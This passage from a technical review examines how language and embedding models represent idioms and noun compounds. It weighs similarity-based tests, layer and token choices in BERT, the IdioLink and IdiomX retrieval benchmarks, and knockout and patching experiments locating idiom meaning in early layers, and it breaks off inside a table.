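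The researchers then replaced the compound in four ways. One of their sentences describes John Paul II as "an effective front man for the catholic church".

| Replacement | Example for "front man" | Similarity to expect from a good model |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym of the whole | representative | High for every compound |
| Synonyms of the separate words | forepart woman | High only for transparent compounds |
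| One of the two words | man | High only for fairly transparent compounds |
| Random words of similar frequency | battlefront serviceman | Low for every compound |

Comparing the vectors of whole sentences shows very little. In BERT, the average similarity between an English sentence and its altered version was 0.988 when the compound was replaced with its true synonym and 0.979 when it was replaced with random words. The sentences average 23 words, and more than 91% of the words stay the same. He and colleagues therefore focused on the vectors of the compound and its replacement, averaged over their tokens.

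They introduced two measures. Affinity asks which of two replacements is closer to the compound:

Affinity = sim(compound, synonym) − sim(compound, word-by-word replacement).

It is positive if the model prefers the synonym. Scaled Similarity corrects for the crowding of a model's vectors:

Scaled Similarity = [sim(compound, replacement) − sim(compound, random phrase)] / [1 − sim(compound, random phrase)].

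It is 1 if the replacement's vector points the same way as the compound's, 0 if the replacement is no closer than a random phrase, and negative if it is further away. (This is 1 minus the kind of error ratio that Liu and Neubig used.)

The dataset's replacements for "eager beaver" are "hard worker" and "restless rodent". In Llama 2, a generative model that Meta released in 2023, similarity to "eager beaver" was 0.66 for "hard worker", 0.53 for "restless rodent" and 0.60 for random phrases. Affinity is 0.66 − 0.53 = 0.13, and the Scaled Similarity of "hard worker" is (0.66 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.15, so Llama 2 narrowly passes. The other seven models placed "eager beaver" closer to "restless rodent" than to "hard worker". In BERT, the similarities were 0.78 for "hard worker", 0.86 for "restless rodent" and 0.92 for the random phrases.

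The next table summarises the results for English compounds in natural sentences. Word2Vec and GloVe use static vectors, ELMo is a contextual model that predates BERT, and the others are transformers. The last two columns give the correlation between Affinity and people's ratings of how compositional each compound is, first for all compounds and then for only those that share no word with their synonym.

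| Model | Scaled Similarity, synonym | Scaled Similarity, word by word | Affinity and ratings | Same, no shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| ELMo | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Sentence-BERT, multilingual | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| BERT | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| BERT, multilingual | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
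| DistilBERT, multilingual | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.17 | not significant |

The synonyms should score close to 1, but no model gets above 0.22. On average, the multilingual versions of BERT and DistilBERT place a compound further from its synonym than from random words. The differences behind these negative scores are smaller than they appear, because where random phrases have a similarity of 0.9, the formula divides by 0.1 and so magnifies any difference tenfold.

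### Why opaque compounds do worse

For a transparent compound like "economic aid", both "financial assistance" and the word-by-word "budgetary assistance" are acceptable, so a good model should have an Affinity near 0. For an opaque compound, the synonym should be clearly closer than the word-by-word substitute. Affinity should therefore fall as compounds become more transparent, but it rose in all eight models. BERT's highest values were for "video game" (0.44) and "parking lot" (0.40). Its highest-ranked idiomatic compound, "box office", came 53rd, and "grey matter" had the lowest value of all, at −0.40. The Portuguese compounds showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43.

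Some of this reflects how the replacements were chosen. Transparent compounds often share a word with their synonym, as "research lab" does with "research facility", and this overlap strongly affects the scores. Garcia and colleagues found that, of the 50 English compounds most similar to their synonyms in BERT-type models, 47 shared words or word pieces with those synonyms. One of the 47 was the fairly idiomatic "ghost town", whose synonym was "abandoned town". Removing these compounds weakens the correlations but leaves most of them well above 0 (last column of the table).

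The word-by-word replacements are also uneven. "Investigation workplace" is such an awkward substitute for "research lab" that almost any synonym would be closer to the original, which raises Affinity for a transparent compound. Opaque compounds also sometimes have one-word synonyms, such as "brain" for "grey matter" and "loser" for "wet blanket", while the word-by-word replacement always has two words, like the compound. If a vector partly reflects the form of a phrase, the matching length alone would favour "silvery material" over "brain". Because of these flaws, the correlations probably overstate how much worse the models do on opaque meanings, but the flaws are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

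Context helped only a little. Natural sentences often make a compound's meaning obvious, while sentences like "This is an eager beaver" give no clue. He et al. saw no real advantage for the natural sentences. The averages do show a small one, with synonyms in English having a higher Scaled Similarity in natural sentences than in uninformative ones for all six contextual models (0.19 against 0.10 for Llama 2, and 0.08 against −0.17 for BERT). But in most of these models the word-by-word replacements also gained, usually by somewhat less. Much of what the vectors absorb from the sentence seems to be its general topic, which any phrase in that position would also absorb.

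### Older and newer models

The results from Zeng and Bhat and from Garcia and colleagues come from models released between 2014 and 2019. Llama 2 is the newest model in He and colleagues' comparison, and it departs furthest from the general pattern on the English compounds. It was the only model to place both "eager beaver" and "grey matter" closer to their synonyms than to word-by-word replacements. It was also the only one with a higher average Scaled Similarity for synonyms than for word-by-word replacements in English. In Portuguese, Word2Vec, GloVe and BERT also had higher averages for synonyms.

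OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, a 2022 model built to produce vectors for search and similar uses, was another partial exception. He et al. could test it only on whole sentences. It was the only one of the nine models in that test whose similarities were consistently higher for transparent compounds, as they should be, when the compound was replaced with one of its words or a word-by-word version. This held for both languages and both kinds of sentence. The correlations were modest, from 0.11 to 0.51, and the model still placed opaque compounds further from their synonyms than it placed transparent compounds from theirs.

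He and colleagues concluded that no model in their sample was clearly better than the others at representing idiomaticity. The averages support this, but the two exceptions suggest that the results may not carry over to later models. Answers to questions about idioms have improved. He and colleagues gave the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT five idiom questions that GPT-3 had failed in Zeng and Bhat's test, and it answered all five sensibly. GPT-3 had, for example, answered that someone who uses every trick in the book for a good grade is a magician rather than a determined student. The ChatGPT test was very small and used only questions that an older model got wrong, and it measured behaviour rather than the vectors that the minimal pairs measure.

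More recent work on vectors has not settled the question. Mi and colleagues compared sentences containing idioms with paraphrased versions, but their aim was to measure how much each word contributes to an idiom's meaning. A high similarity between two nearly identical sentences is also weak evidence without a misleading alternative for comparison. *IdioLink* (2026) frames the question as a search task, which the next section covers.

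### Measuring from the meaning

Affinity is a harder test than it may seem because it measures both similarities from the idiom's vector. In the toy example from the discussion of self-attention, the vector for "kick the bucket" is (0.5, 1.5, 1), where the last coordinate stands for "die". Its similarity is 0.53 to "die" but 0.85 to the literal blend, (0.5, 1.5, 0). If "boot the pail" gets that literal vector, the idiom's Affinity is about −0.31. The toy model fails the test even though its vector for the idiom includes the right meaning, because that vector also includes the literal words.

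Comparing each phrase with "die" gives a different result. In the toy model, the similarity of "die" is 0.53 to "kick the bucket" and 0 to "boot the pail", so by this measure the model clearly distinguishes the idiom from its literal imitation.

Gomes, whose work on attention heads in Gemma 2 came up earlier, used this second kind of comparison. Gomes compared the sentence "That was easy" with "a piece of cake" and with altered versions of the idiom that had one word swapped for a similar one. By the fourth layer, the idiom had a similarity of about 0.6 to "That was easy", while the altered versions stayed below about 0.45. The model had apparently already added something to the idiom that the altered versions lacked. In later layers all the similarities rose together, which Gomes attributes to the changing geometry of the vectors.

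This comparison doesn't show how often models succeed, because Gomes used it to choose idioms for further study. An idiom qualified only if it was closer to its meaning than the altered versions were in at least one layer. The comparison does show that a model may have computed an idiom's meaning even when it fails the Affinity test. Researchers could find out how common this is from the existing minimal pairs, by comparing the sentences containing "hard worker" and "restless rodent" with each other.

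### Detecting an idiom without knowing what it means

Models do far better at deciding whether a phrase is literal or idiomatic in a given sentence. Zeng and Bhat's classifier was right 93.7% of the time, while always answering "idiomatic" would have been right 77.6% of the time.

Accuracy was still 86% with the idiom blanked out, so context alone accounts for about half of that improvement (8.4 of 16.1 points). A reader can often tell from a sentence's topic whether a phrase is literal, even without knowing its figurative meaning.

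The other half of the improvement depends on the idiom's words, but not necessarily on its meaning. Some phrases, such as "behind closed doors", are almost always figurative, and a classifier can learn this from training without learning that the phrase is about secrecy. Zeng and Bhat's add-on module, described in a later section, raised the clustering score from 0.45 to 0.65 while detection accuracy stayed at about 93%. This is further evidence that how well a model detects idioms is separate from how well it represents their meaning.

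*AStitchInLanguageModels* (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset for studying both idiom detection and idiom representation. It has 4,558 English examples of 223 noun compounds and 1,872 Portuguese examples of 113. Human judges labelled the compound's meaning in each example. "Gold mine", for instance, is a source of fortune in one sentence, an actual mine in another and the name of a restaurant in a third.

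The detection model was XLNet, a transformer from 2019, fine-tuned on English sentences with the compound given alongside each one. Its F-score was 0.83 on compounds that were not in its training data, 0.87 after training on one example of each use, and 0.97 after training on up to four examples of each meaning.

The representation test replaces the compound with a paraphrase of either the right meaning or a wrong one. In a sentence about housing policy that "skews the big picture", the right paraphrase is "whole situation" and the wrong one is "large image". Let E be the original sentence, C the version with the correct paraphrase and W the version with the wrong one. The targets are

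sim(E, C) = 1 and sim(E, W) = sim(C, W).

The original sentence should have the same similarities to other sentences as its correct paraphrase does. A model's score is the rank correlation between its similarities and these targets. The literal paraphrases are deliberately close to the original wording, so a model that matches words will favor the wrong paraphrase whenever the expression is used idiomatically. For example, the literal paraphrase of "night owl" is "night hooter", while the idiomatic one is "nocturnal person".

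A version of BERT trained to judge ordinary sentence similarity scored 0.22 on the English compounds, while such models score close to 0.9 on standard similarity benchmarks. These scores are correlations, so they are not on the same scale as F-scores. The same model scored 0.74 on the full test set, which mixes the compounds with ordinary sentence pairs, so the overall score alone would have hidden the failure. Fine-tuning on similarity examples that included idioms raised the score on the compounds from 0.22 to 0.63.

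Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also tried giving each compound a single new token. This version scored 0.46 after further training on about 220,000 sentences that contained the compounds. But it already scored 0.40 before this training, when the new tokens had random vectors that carried practically no information about what the compounds mean. BERT therefore represented these sentences better with a nearly meaningless symbol in place of the compound than with the compound's own words. Rarity alone is a poor explanation for this, because a model that merely lacked the idiomatic meaning should do about equally badly either way. The literal words must have been shifting the sentence vector towards the wrong paraphrase.

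## Is the idiomatic meaning missing, or lost when one vector is read out?

A twelve-layer model like BERT produces 39 vectors for "kick the bucket" when it reads a sentence containing the idiom, because each of the three words has one vector on input and one after every layer. Most of the poor results for idioms come from tests that use a single vector made from such a set. Choosing different layers and tokens can turn a weak score into a strong one for the same model and phrases, so a weak score is poor evidence that the meaning is missing. Strong scores can also mislead, because a model can do well on some of these tests without representing what an idiom means.

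### One model, 41,496 scores

In compositionality prediction, a program ranks noun compounds from opaque to transparent, and researchers correlate its ranking with people's ratings. Miletić and Schulte im Walde's survey describes a 2021 test that used BERT's last four layers to compare its vector for a compound in a sentence with its vector for the compound alone. The correlation was only 0.37, while static word vectors had already reached 0.73.

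Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *A Systematic Search for Compound Semantics in Pretrained BERT Architectures*, varied how they extracted and compared vectors from an unchanged BERT. They ran it on up to 1,000 web sentences for each of 280 compounds. Their 41,496 setups covered all 91 ranges of consecutive layers, 19 ways of comparing vectors, and different sentence lengths, numbers of sentences and ways of combining vectors. In the table below, "context" means the average vector of the other words in the sentence.

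| Setup | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| BERT, context against start marker, layers 1–4 (worst) | −0.649 |
| BERT, best result from averaging or summing the last four layers | 0.248 |
| BERT, 2021 test | 0.37 |
| BERT, compound's words against context, layer 1 (best) | 0.706 |
| Static vectors, one token per compound | 0.726 |

The 0.706 is the best of thousands of attempts on the same 280 compounds and was not confirmed on a separate set, so it probably overstates BERT's performance somewhat. The first layer's advantage is more than a chance result, though, because setups that used only that layer averaged 0.373, compared with about 0.14 across all setups. The figure for static vectors is also the best of many attempts, on 180 of the compounds, but Cordeiro, Villavicencio and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Compositionality Prediction of Nominal Compounds*, tested that setup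 on 100 further compounds and got 0.733.

### Why the first layer wins

Let a be the cosine similarity between a compound's first word and the context, and b the similarity between its second word and the context. One of the best setups scores the compound as

a + b + ab,

where a high score means "compositional". Take the sentence "She volunteered as a guinea pig for a new vaccine." After one layer, the vectors for "guinea" and "pig" probably still reflect mostly an animal, and nothing else in the sentence is about animals, so a and b are low. In a sentence about health insurance, "health" and "insurance" fit well with words like "doctor" and "premium".

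This method needs only the literal meanings of the words. BERT could rank "guinea pig" as opaque without any vector that represents a test subject. In their survey, Miletić and Schulte im Walde suggest that early layers succeed for much the same reason, since the task may only require spotting a mismatch between an expression and its context. Later layers mix more of the context into each word, which would hide the mismatch. In a small Slovene study they describe, the two words of a phrase were more similar at the input in literal phrases than in metaphorical ones, but this difference shrank over the layers.

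A model that represented the compound's meaning might even do worse. If a later layer turned "guinea pig" into a vector for a test subject, that vector would fit well with "volunteered" and "vaccine", so the formula would score the compound as transparent. A correlation that is strong in layer 1 and weak in the late layers therefore doesn't show which layers represent the meaning.

Cordeiro and colleagues tested the static vectors differently, by joining each compound into one token, such as "monkey_business", so that Word2Vec learned a vector for it. They then compared this vector with an equal-weight combination of the vectors for "monkey" and "business". This comes closer to testing meaning, because the compound's vector isn't built from the vectors of its words. But like the tree reconstruction error, the score measures only distance from the words. The near tie between 0.71 and 0.73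 doesn't show that BERT and Word2Vec represent compounds equally well.

### No single best place to look

Most studies in the survey favour the lower layers, including a comparison of over 25,000 pairs of paraphrases in which the best single layer was again the first. There are exceptions. Buijtelaar and Pezzelle (2023), in *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds*, found that the higher layers represented compound meaning best. In a test of paraphrase recognition, non-idiomatic expressions did best at the input layer and got worse from there, while idiomatic ones did about equally well at every layer. (The next section covers experiments that intervene in particular layers.)

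The choice of tokens matters about as much. In the search over BERT setups, all the weakest comparisons used the start marker, and none that included it scored above 0.611. Averaging the phrase's own tokens usually works better, although the start marker did well in DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Summing the vectors instead of averaging them makes little difference, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length. The best correlation rose from 0.622 with 10 example sentences per compound to 0.706 with 1,000.

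### Searching for a meaning

A search task comes closer to testing meaning, because the model has to match an idiom with texts that express the same idea in other words. *IdioLink*, released in May 2026, builds such a task from 107 idioms that are fairly frequent in the MAGPIE corpus. Each is figurative in 25% to 75% of its uses there, which excludes the many idioms that people rarely use literally. Google's Gemini models wrote 100 short documents per idiom, spread over ten subjects such as sport and medicine. Human annotators checked all the texts for 13 of the test idioms, and for the rest they reviewed the texts that an automatic check had flagged.

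| Document type | Number per idiom | What it could look like for "break the ice" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 40 | A ship breaks the ice in a harbour |
| Idiomatic | 20 | A joke breaks the ice at a meeting |
| Simplification | 20 | The same text about the meeting, with "eases the tension" instead of the idiom |
| Sense | 20 | A separate text about easing tension, without the idiom |

This gives 10,700 documents. Half of the 2,140 queries use an idiom literally and half use one figuratively. A literal query should retrieve the 40 literal documents for its idiom, and a figurative query should retrieve the other 60.

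The main measure is R-Precision. If a query has R relevant documents, it is the share of the top R results that are relevant:

R-Precision = (relevant documents in the top R) / R.

Here R is 40 for literal queries and 60 for figurative ones. The other measure, nDCG@10, looks only at the first ten results and gives more weight to those near the top:

nDCG@10 = [Σᵢ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / 4.54,

where i runs from 1 to 10 and relᵢ is 1 if the result at rank i is relevant and 0 otherwise. A relevant result adds 1 to the sum at rank 1 but only 0.29 at rank 10. Dividing by 4.54 gives ten relevant results a score of 1. The scores below use a scale from 0 to 100.

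*IdioLink* compares 24 embedding models with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. By default, each model turns the whole query into one vector. In a variant, the model still reads the whole query, but the query vector is the average of only the idiom's final-layer token vectors. The researchers also tried adding an instruction that names the idiom and asks for documents "conveying the same conceptual meaning". The documents always kept their ordinary whole-text vectors. The R-Precision scores, averaged over the 24 models, were as follows.

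| Query vector | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 20.5 | 31.1 |
| Idiom's tokens only | 32.7 | 42.5 |

Using only the idiom's tokens added 12.1 points, and combining this with the instruction added 22.0. The paper reports a gain of 11.2 points for the instruction alone, but its scores for the individual models give an average gain of 10.5.

Not every model improved. Using only the idiom's tokens cut the score of the largest model, BGE-multilingual-gemma2, from 37.5 to 12.7 and slightly lowered Lychee-embed's. These two models may not have learned to make the vectors of individual tokens comparable with those of whole documents. Stella and BGE-M3 gained practically nothing from the instruction.

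Model size did not reliably predict the score. InstructOR-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored highest at 59.1. With both changes, the Qwen3 models improved with size, scoring 31.7 at 0.6 billion parameters, 39.0 at 4 billion and 49.5 at 8 billion. In the GTE family, however, the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 50.4, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 40.1.

### Was the meaning there but diluted?

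These results may mean that the models had computed the idiom's meaning, but averaging over the whole sentence obscured it. A three-word idiom contributes only 12% of an average over 25 tokens. Averaging over the idiom alone doesn't change its token vectors, so whatever raised the score was already in them. This argument doesn't apply to the instruction, which changes the input and therefore the vectors.

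The score can rise without the figurative meaning, though, because the idiom's words also help the search. *IdioLink* tests this in its appendix with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and doesn't represent meaning. BM25 scored 36.0 with the whole sentence as the query and 49.2 with only the idiom's words. This gain of 13.2 points is larger than the embedding models' average gain of 12.1.

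The design of the collection explains BM25's score of 49.2. For each idiom, 60 documents contain its words, 40 literally and 20 idiomatically. Suppose a program finds these 60 and ranks them in random order. For a figurative query, 20 of its top 60 results are relevant, or 33.3%. For a literal query, about two thirds of its top 40 are relevant. The average is 50%, close to BM25's score.

If the program could also distinguish literal from figurative uses, but had no information about what any idiom means, its R-Precision would be 100% on literal queries. On figurative queries it would still be only 33.3%, because the program couldn't find the 40 documents that paraphrase the idiom. Its average R-Precision would be 66.7%, and its nDCG@10 would be perfect, since the 20 idiomatic documents more than fill the first ten places. None of the 24 models reached an R-Precision of 66.7%, so their scores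 don't prove that any of them linked an idiom to its paraphrases, although some may well have.

Separate scores for the two kinds of query would help settle this, because a score well above 33.3% on figurative queries would mean the model had found paraphrases. *IdioLink* gives only combined scores. Its figures also contradict its claim that embedding models consistently beat BM25 once they use only the idiom's tokens. Only 3 of the 24 models beat BM25's score of 49.2 that way, and 7 did when they also had the instruction.

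The nDCG@10 scores offer some support for dilution. When BM25 used only the idiom's words, its score fell from 59.1 to 49.9, about what ranking the documents containing the idiom at random would give, while the embedding models' scores rose by an average of 13.5 points. InstructOR-XL reached 74.6 without the instruction. The vectors of the idiom's tokens apparently contain information about whether the idiom is literal or figurative in that sentence, and the whole-sentence vector partly obscures it. Distinguishing literal from figurative use is a weaker result than recovering the idiom's meaning.

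The default results are also not clearly failures. A sentence in which a joke breaks the ice at a trade negotiation is about trade as well as easing tension. Unless the idiom is marked, nothing in the input shows that the search is for the idiom, so returning other documents about trade is reasonable. Marking the idiom both undoes the dilution and specifies what the query is about. The instruction does this explicitly, and it also repeats the idiom's words, which should favour documents that contain them. Sentence-BERT's score rose from 18.3 to 32.6 even though it had no training with instructions.

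### What 440 examples could and couldn't teach

Fine-tuning addresses this objection, because a model can learn what the search is for without anyone marking the idiom in each query. *IdioLink* fine-tuned five models on 440 queries covering 22 idioms. For each query, training moved one relevant document closer to the query and five others farther away. Three of the five came from other idioms, and two contained or paraphrased the same idiom in the opposite use. The table gives R-Precision for models trained on ordinary sentence vectors without instructions.

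| Model | Whole sentence, before → after | Idiom's tokens only, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 18.3 → 42.1 | 40.9 → 51.8 |
| Drama | 19.7 → 50.3 | 52.0 → 60.7 |
| E5 | 20.0 → 55.4 | 30.2 → 58.6 |
| BGE-M3 | 22.5 → 51.4 | 30.1 → 55.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 15.7 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 51.3 |

None of the 75 test idioms appeared in the training data, so the models must have learned to use information they already had, not the idioms' meanings. The advantage of marking the idiom also shrank in every model, from 10.2 points to 3.2 in E5, so the models had become better at finding the important part of a sentence on their own. Adding instructions or using only the idiom's tokens *during* training mostly made the results worse.

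This is the best evidence in *IdioLink* that a default sentence vector captures less than the model has computed. But it has the same gap as before. Every score is still below 66.7, and the training examples directly taught the models to separate literal from figurative uses. With whole-sentence vectors, E5's nDCG@10 rose from 38.5 to 81.8, a gain that a model could achieve by focusing on the repeated phrase and recognising how the sentence uses it.

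### Removing the shared words

*IdiomX* (Sharara and Abi Akl, 2026) includes a task in which a model is given an Arabic sentence and has to find the English idiom that expresses its meaning. The difference in language would prevent the model from simply matching words. The full collection has over 190,000 examples, many of them written by language models.

| Model | Right idiom ranked first | Right idiom in the top five |
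|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MiniLM | 15.9% | 25.4% |
| Multilingual E5 | 19.1% | 31.0% |
| Multilingual E5, fine-tuned | 57.8% | 76.1% |

The English tasks show how much shared words can help. When the query was a sentence that used the idiom, a version of MiniLM ranked the right idiom first 64.0% of the time, and adding BM25 raised this to 76.1%. In another task, where the system had to retrieve an idiom's meaning, adding BM25 raised the share of correct first results from 35.5% to 65.9%. The entries in that task included the idiom as well as its meaning, so a keyword match could find the right entry without using the definition.

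The Arabic task avoids this shortcut, but it doesn't isolate idiom understanding either. Sharara and Abi Akl represented each English idiom by Arabic example sentences and Arabic explanations of its meaning, so the models could match Arabic with Arabic without interpreting the English words. Some queries also express the meaning quite literally. For example, the answer to a query about sharing your worries with others to lighten them is "a problem shared is a problem halved".

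Some of the errors seem to come from arbitrary labels more than from failures to understand. For a sentence about slowing down your speech so that everyone can understand you, the fine-tuned model chose "please speak more slowly". The benchmark counted this as wrong because the expected answer was "slow down".

Fine-tuning tripled E5's score, but this doesn't show that the model already encoded the idioms' meanings. Sharara and Abi Akl split their data by example instead of by idiom, so the same idiom could appear in both training and test sentences. E5 could have learned which Arabic meanings go with which idiom during fine-tuning. Keeping all examples of the test idioms out of training, and representing each idiom only by its English words, would test whether the model encoded their meanings before fine-tuning.

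## Where in the network is an idiom's meaning computed?

In the models researchers have examined most closely, the figurative meaning of a well-known idiom appears within the first few layers, mostly at the idiom's last word. Attention brings information about the earlier words to that position, and MLP layers then seem to turn the combined information into the figurative meaning. The evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change vectors inside a network and measure the effect on later vectors or the output.

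### Knockout and activation patching

A knockout tests whether a model needs a particular component, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. The researcher replaces that component's output with zeros, or with its average over many sentences, while the model processes a sentence, then compares the new prediction with the original one.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on sentence A and saves one component's output, then runs the model on sentence B with the saved output in place of B's own. If the prediction for B then resembles the one for A, the component's output carried information that distinguishes the two sentences and affects the prediction.

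In the toy example from the discussion of self-attention, one MLP unit added "die" to the vector at "bucket". Knocking out that unit changes the vector for "kick the bucket" from (0.5, 1.5, 1) to (0.5, 1.5, 0), which contains only the literal words. Patching the unit's output from "kick the bucket" into "fill the bucket" changes that phrase's vector from (0, 1.5, 0) to (0, 1.5, 1), which includes "die" even though the phrase has nothing to do with dying.

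Both methods give later layers combinations of vectors that might never occur with ordinary text. A worse prediction could therefore mean that the component held the idiom's meaning, or only that the intervention disrupted the model. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a comparison, such as the same intervention on a literal sentence.

### Recalling an idiom's last word

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, studied how models complete idioms from memory. Someone who had never heard "crying over spilt milk" could just as well expect it to end in "wine" or "juice". The researchers collected 814 idioms of at least four words, leaving out those whose last word was easy to guess from the others, such as "boys will be boys". GPT-2 medium completed 44.7% of the idioms correctly and GPT-2 large completed 48.2%, compared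 with 28.3% for BERT base and 37.5% for BERT large.

Haviv and colleagues traced how these predictions formed by applying the model's final step, which turns a vector into word probabilities, to the vectors from every layer. When a model completed an idiom correctly, the right word typically started thousands of places down the ranking and rose to near the top while its probability was still close to zero. In GPT-2 large, this first stage lasted until about layer 20 of 36. The probability then climbed steeply and ended above 0.6 on average. For ordinary Wikipedia text and for idioms the models got wrong, the predicted word's probability reached only about 0.2, and the two stages were much less distinct.

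They then switched off MLP units in GPT-2 medium while it completed 100 memorised idioms. Switching off all but a layer's ten strongest units often changed the predicted word in early layers, but this effect fell steeply over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, it rarely changed the word and mostly lowered the model's confidence. The early layers therefore seem to retrieve the word. The intervention changed every prediction when applied to the first layer, but removing most of that layer's MLP output might well disrupt any prediction, memorised or not, and the test included only memorised idioms.

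Memorised facts, such as Jean Marais's native language, went through the same two stages, so the pattern seems typical of recall. The pattern also concerns an idiom's wording more than its meaning. GPT-2 can predict "milk" without representing the idea of pointless regret, and it makes that prediction before it has processed the whole idiom.

### Merging several tokens into one meaning

Like idioms, words split into pieces require a model to link several tokens to one meaning. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama 2 7B does this. They gave the model words that have their own token, such as "poor", both intact and split in two (po·or). Near the end of the network, they compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word. The similarity was 0.91 for po·or, so the model had largely put the word back together, but only 0.48 for err·or.

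These two words share their last piece, so any difference at that position must come from the first piece, through attention. Across 6,409 such pairs, Busigin and Pinter patched the output of layer 1 attention from the successful word into the failed one, which closed 53% of the gap between the two words' vectors. (They number layers from 0, as do the two idiom studies described next, so layer 1 is the second layer.) For pairs that share their first piece, such as fo·lder and fo·od, patching attention closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. Apparently, attention passes on information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

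The attention patch closed only 6.2% of the gap for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure, so attention's effect is not equally strong for all neighbouring tokens. All twelve models in the study showed this division between attention and MLP layers, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, which makes the distance between two tokens directly available to attention, needed one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten.

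This method requires an intact version of each word, so it can't test words that have no token of their own. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested such words by inserting the vector from a word's last piece into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B wrote out the full word 64% of the time. For 77.4% of the words, a vector from at least one layer was enough. A single position can therefore contain enough information for the model to spell a whole word.

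Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found another sign of merging. They trained simple classifiers to identify a token and its neighbours from that token's vector. In the early layers, the classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of words and names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. The model seems to replace information about the separate tokens with information about the whole unit. Kaplan and colleagues' result fits this, because a model that has identified the word can still reproduce its spelling.

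*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes the hypothesis that early layers merge the tokens of phrases as well as words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that models may store "break a leg" as a unit, but their main tests covered only words and names. Idioms are an in-between case because their meanings are as arbitrary as those of words split into several tokens, but their individual tokens also have useful meanings, like those in "the cat".

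### Disabling the figurative reading

Oh and colleagues ran knockout and patching experiments on idioms, mainly in Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with 16 layers. They chose 245 idioms whose literal meaning people had rated as plausible, and put each one into a sentence that stops before a revealing word:

He would kick the bucket because he was so …

"Old" or "sick" would suit the figurative reading, and "angry" the literal one. To score the two readings, the researchers had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, write a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). They then compared how strongly the larger model predicted each possible next token after the two paraphrases. The 20 tokens that gained most from the figurative version formed a set C_F, and the 20 that gained most from the literal version formed C_L. The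 scores for a sentence s are the total probabilities that the model under study gives to these sets:

F(s) = Σ p(w | s) for w in C_F, and L(s) = Σ p(w | s) for w in C_L.

Next, they knocked out one attention or MLP layer at a time at the idiom's tokens, replacing its output with its average over all the idiom sentences. Disabling attention in layer 1 lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Disabling the MLP in layer 0, 1 or 2 had a similar effect, while from layer 4 onwards neither kind of knockout made much difference. The rise in the literal score suggests that the early layers had been favouring the figurative reading, since simply disrupting the model would probably have lowered both scores.

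The same knockouts in layer 1 affected the two paraphrases much less. "Kick the container" has as many words as "kick the bucket", so layer 1 isn't equally important for every phrase of that length. The comparison doesn't show whether layer 1 also matters for names and other fixed expressions. Disabling the MLP in layer 0 strongly affected all the sentences, so its role is probably more general. Oh and colleagues found the same early-layer pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

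GPT-2 seemed to need more layers than this to recall an idiom's last word. The two studies measured different things, but position encoding may also partly explain the difference, since GPT-2 learns absolute positions and the Llama models use rotary encoding.

### Moving the figurative meaning into a literal sentence

A knockout shows that a model needs a component, but not that the component's output is enough to produce the figurative reading. To test whether it is enough, Oh and colleagues identified the 20 attention heads whose removal most consistently lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. They then ran the model on the literal paraphrase and patched in the outputs that these heads and the early MLP layers had produced on the idiom sentence.

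| Patched into the literal paraphrase | Mean change in figurative score | Mean change in literal score |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom-related components | +0.17 | −0.29 |
| Random components | −0.008 | −0.005 |

An ordinary transformer, with a subword tokeniser and self-attention, computed something at the idiom's tokens that shifted the continuations of a literal sentence towards the figurative ones. This is direct evidence against the claim that transformers cannot represent idiomatic meaning.

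The effect varied greatly between idioms, though, with a standard deviation of 0.49 for the figurative score and 0.58 for the literal one. The scores are total probabilities, so they can't change by more than 1. Given that limit, the patch must have moved some idioms' scores in the wrong direction to produce averages this small with spreads this wide.

The random heads are also a weaker control than they seem. Of the 20 heads that Oh and colleagues selected, 18 are in layers 0 to 3, compared with 4 of the 20 random heads. Later layers had already been shown to matter little at the idiom's tokens, so random heads from the same early layers would have been a fairer control.

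Some of the machine-generated token sets fit their readings poorly. The figurative set for "They were up the creek" includes "mess" and "threat" but also "new", "long" and "large". The literal set for "They let him off the hook" contains "fish" but also "criminal" and "thief". Such tokens probably add noise to the scores more than they bias them toward one reading, but they make the scores for individual idioms hard to trust.

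### How both readings stay available

The literal meaning remains alongside the figurative one. Oh and colleagues traced two routes from the idiom to the final prediction. In one, information from the idiom moves to the next word, "because", and then to the last position. In the other, it moves directly from the idiom's tokens to the last position.

To test the route through "because", they replaced the vector at that word with the vector at the same word in one of the paraphrases. To test the direct route, they replaced the vectors at the idiom's tokens but restored the original information at "because". The table gives the largest change in any layer.

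| Route tested | Source of the new vectors | Figurative score | Literal score |
|---|---|---|---|
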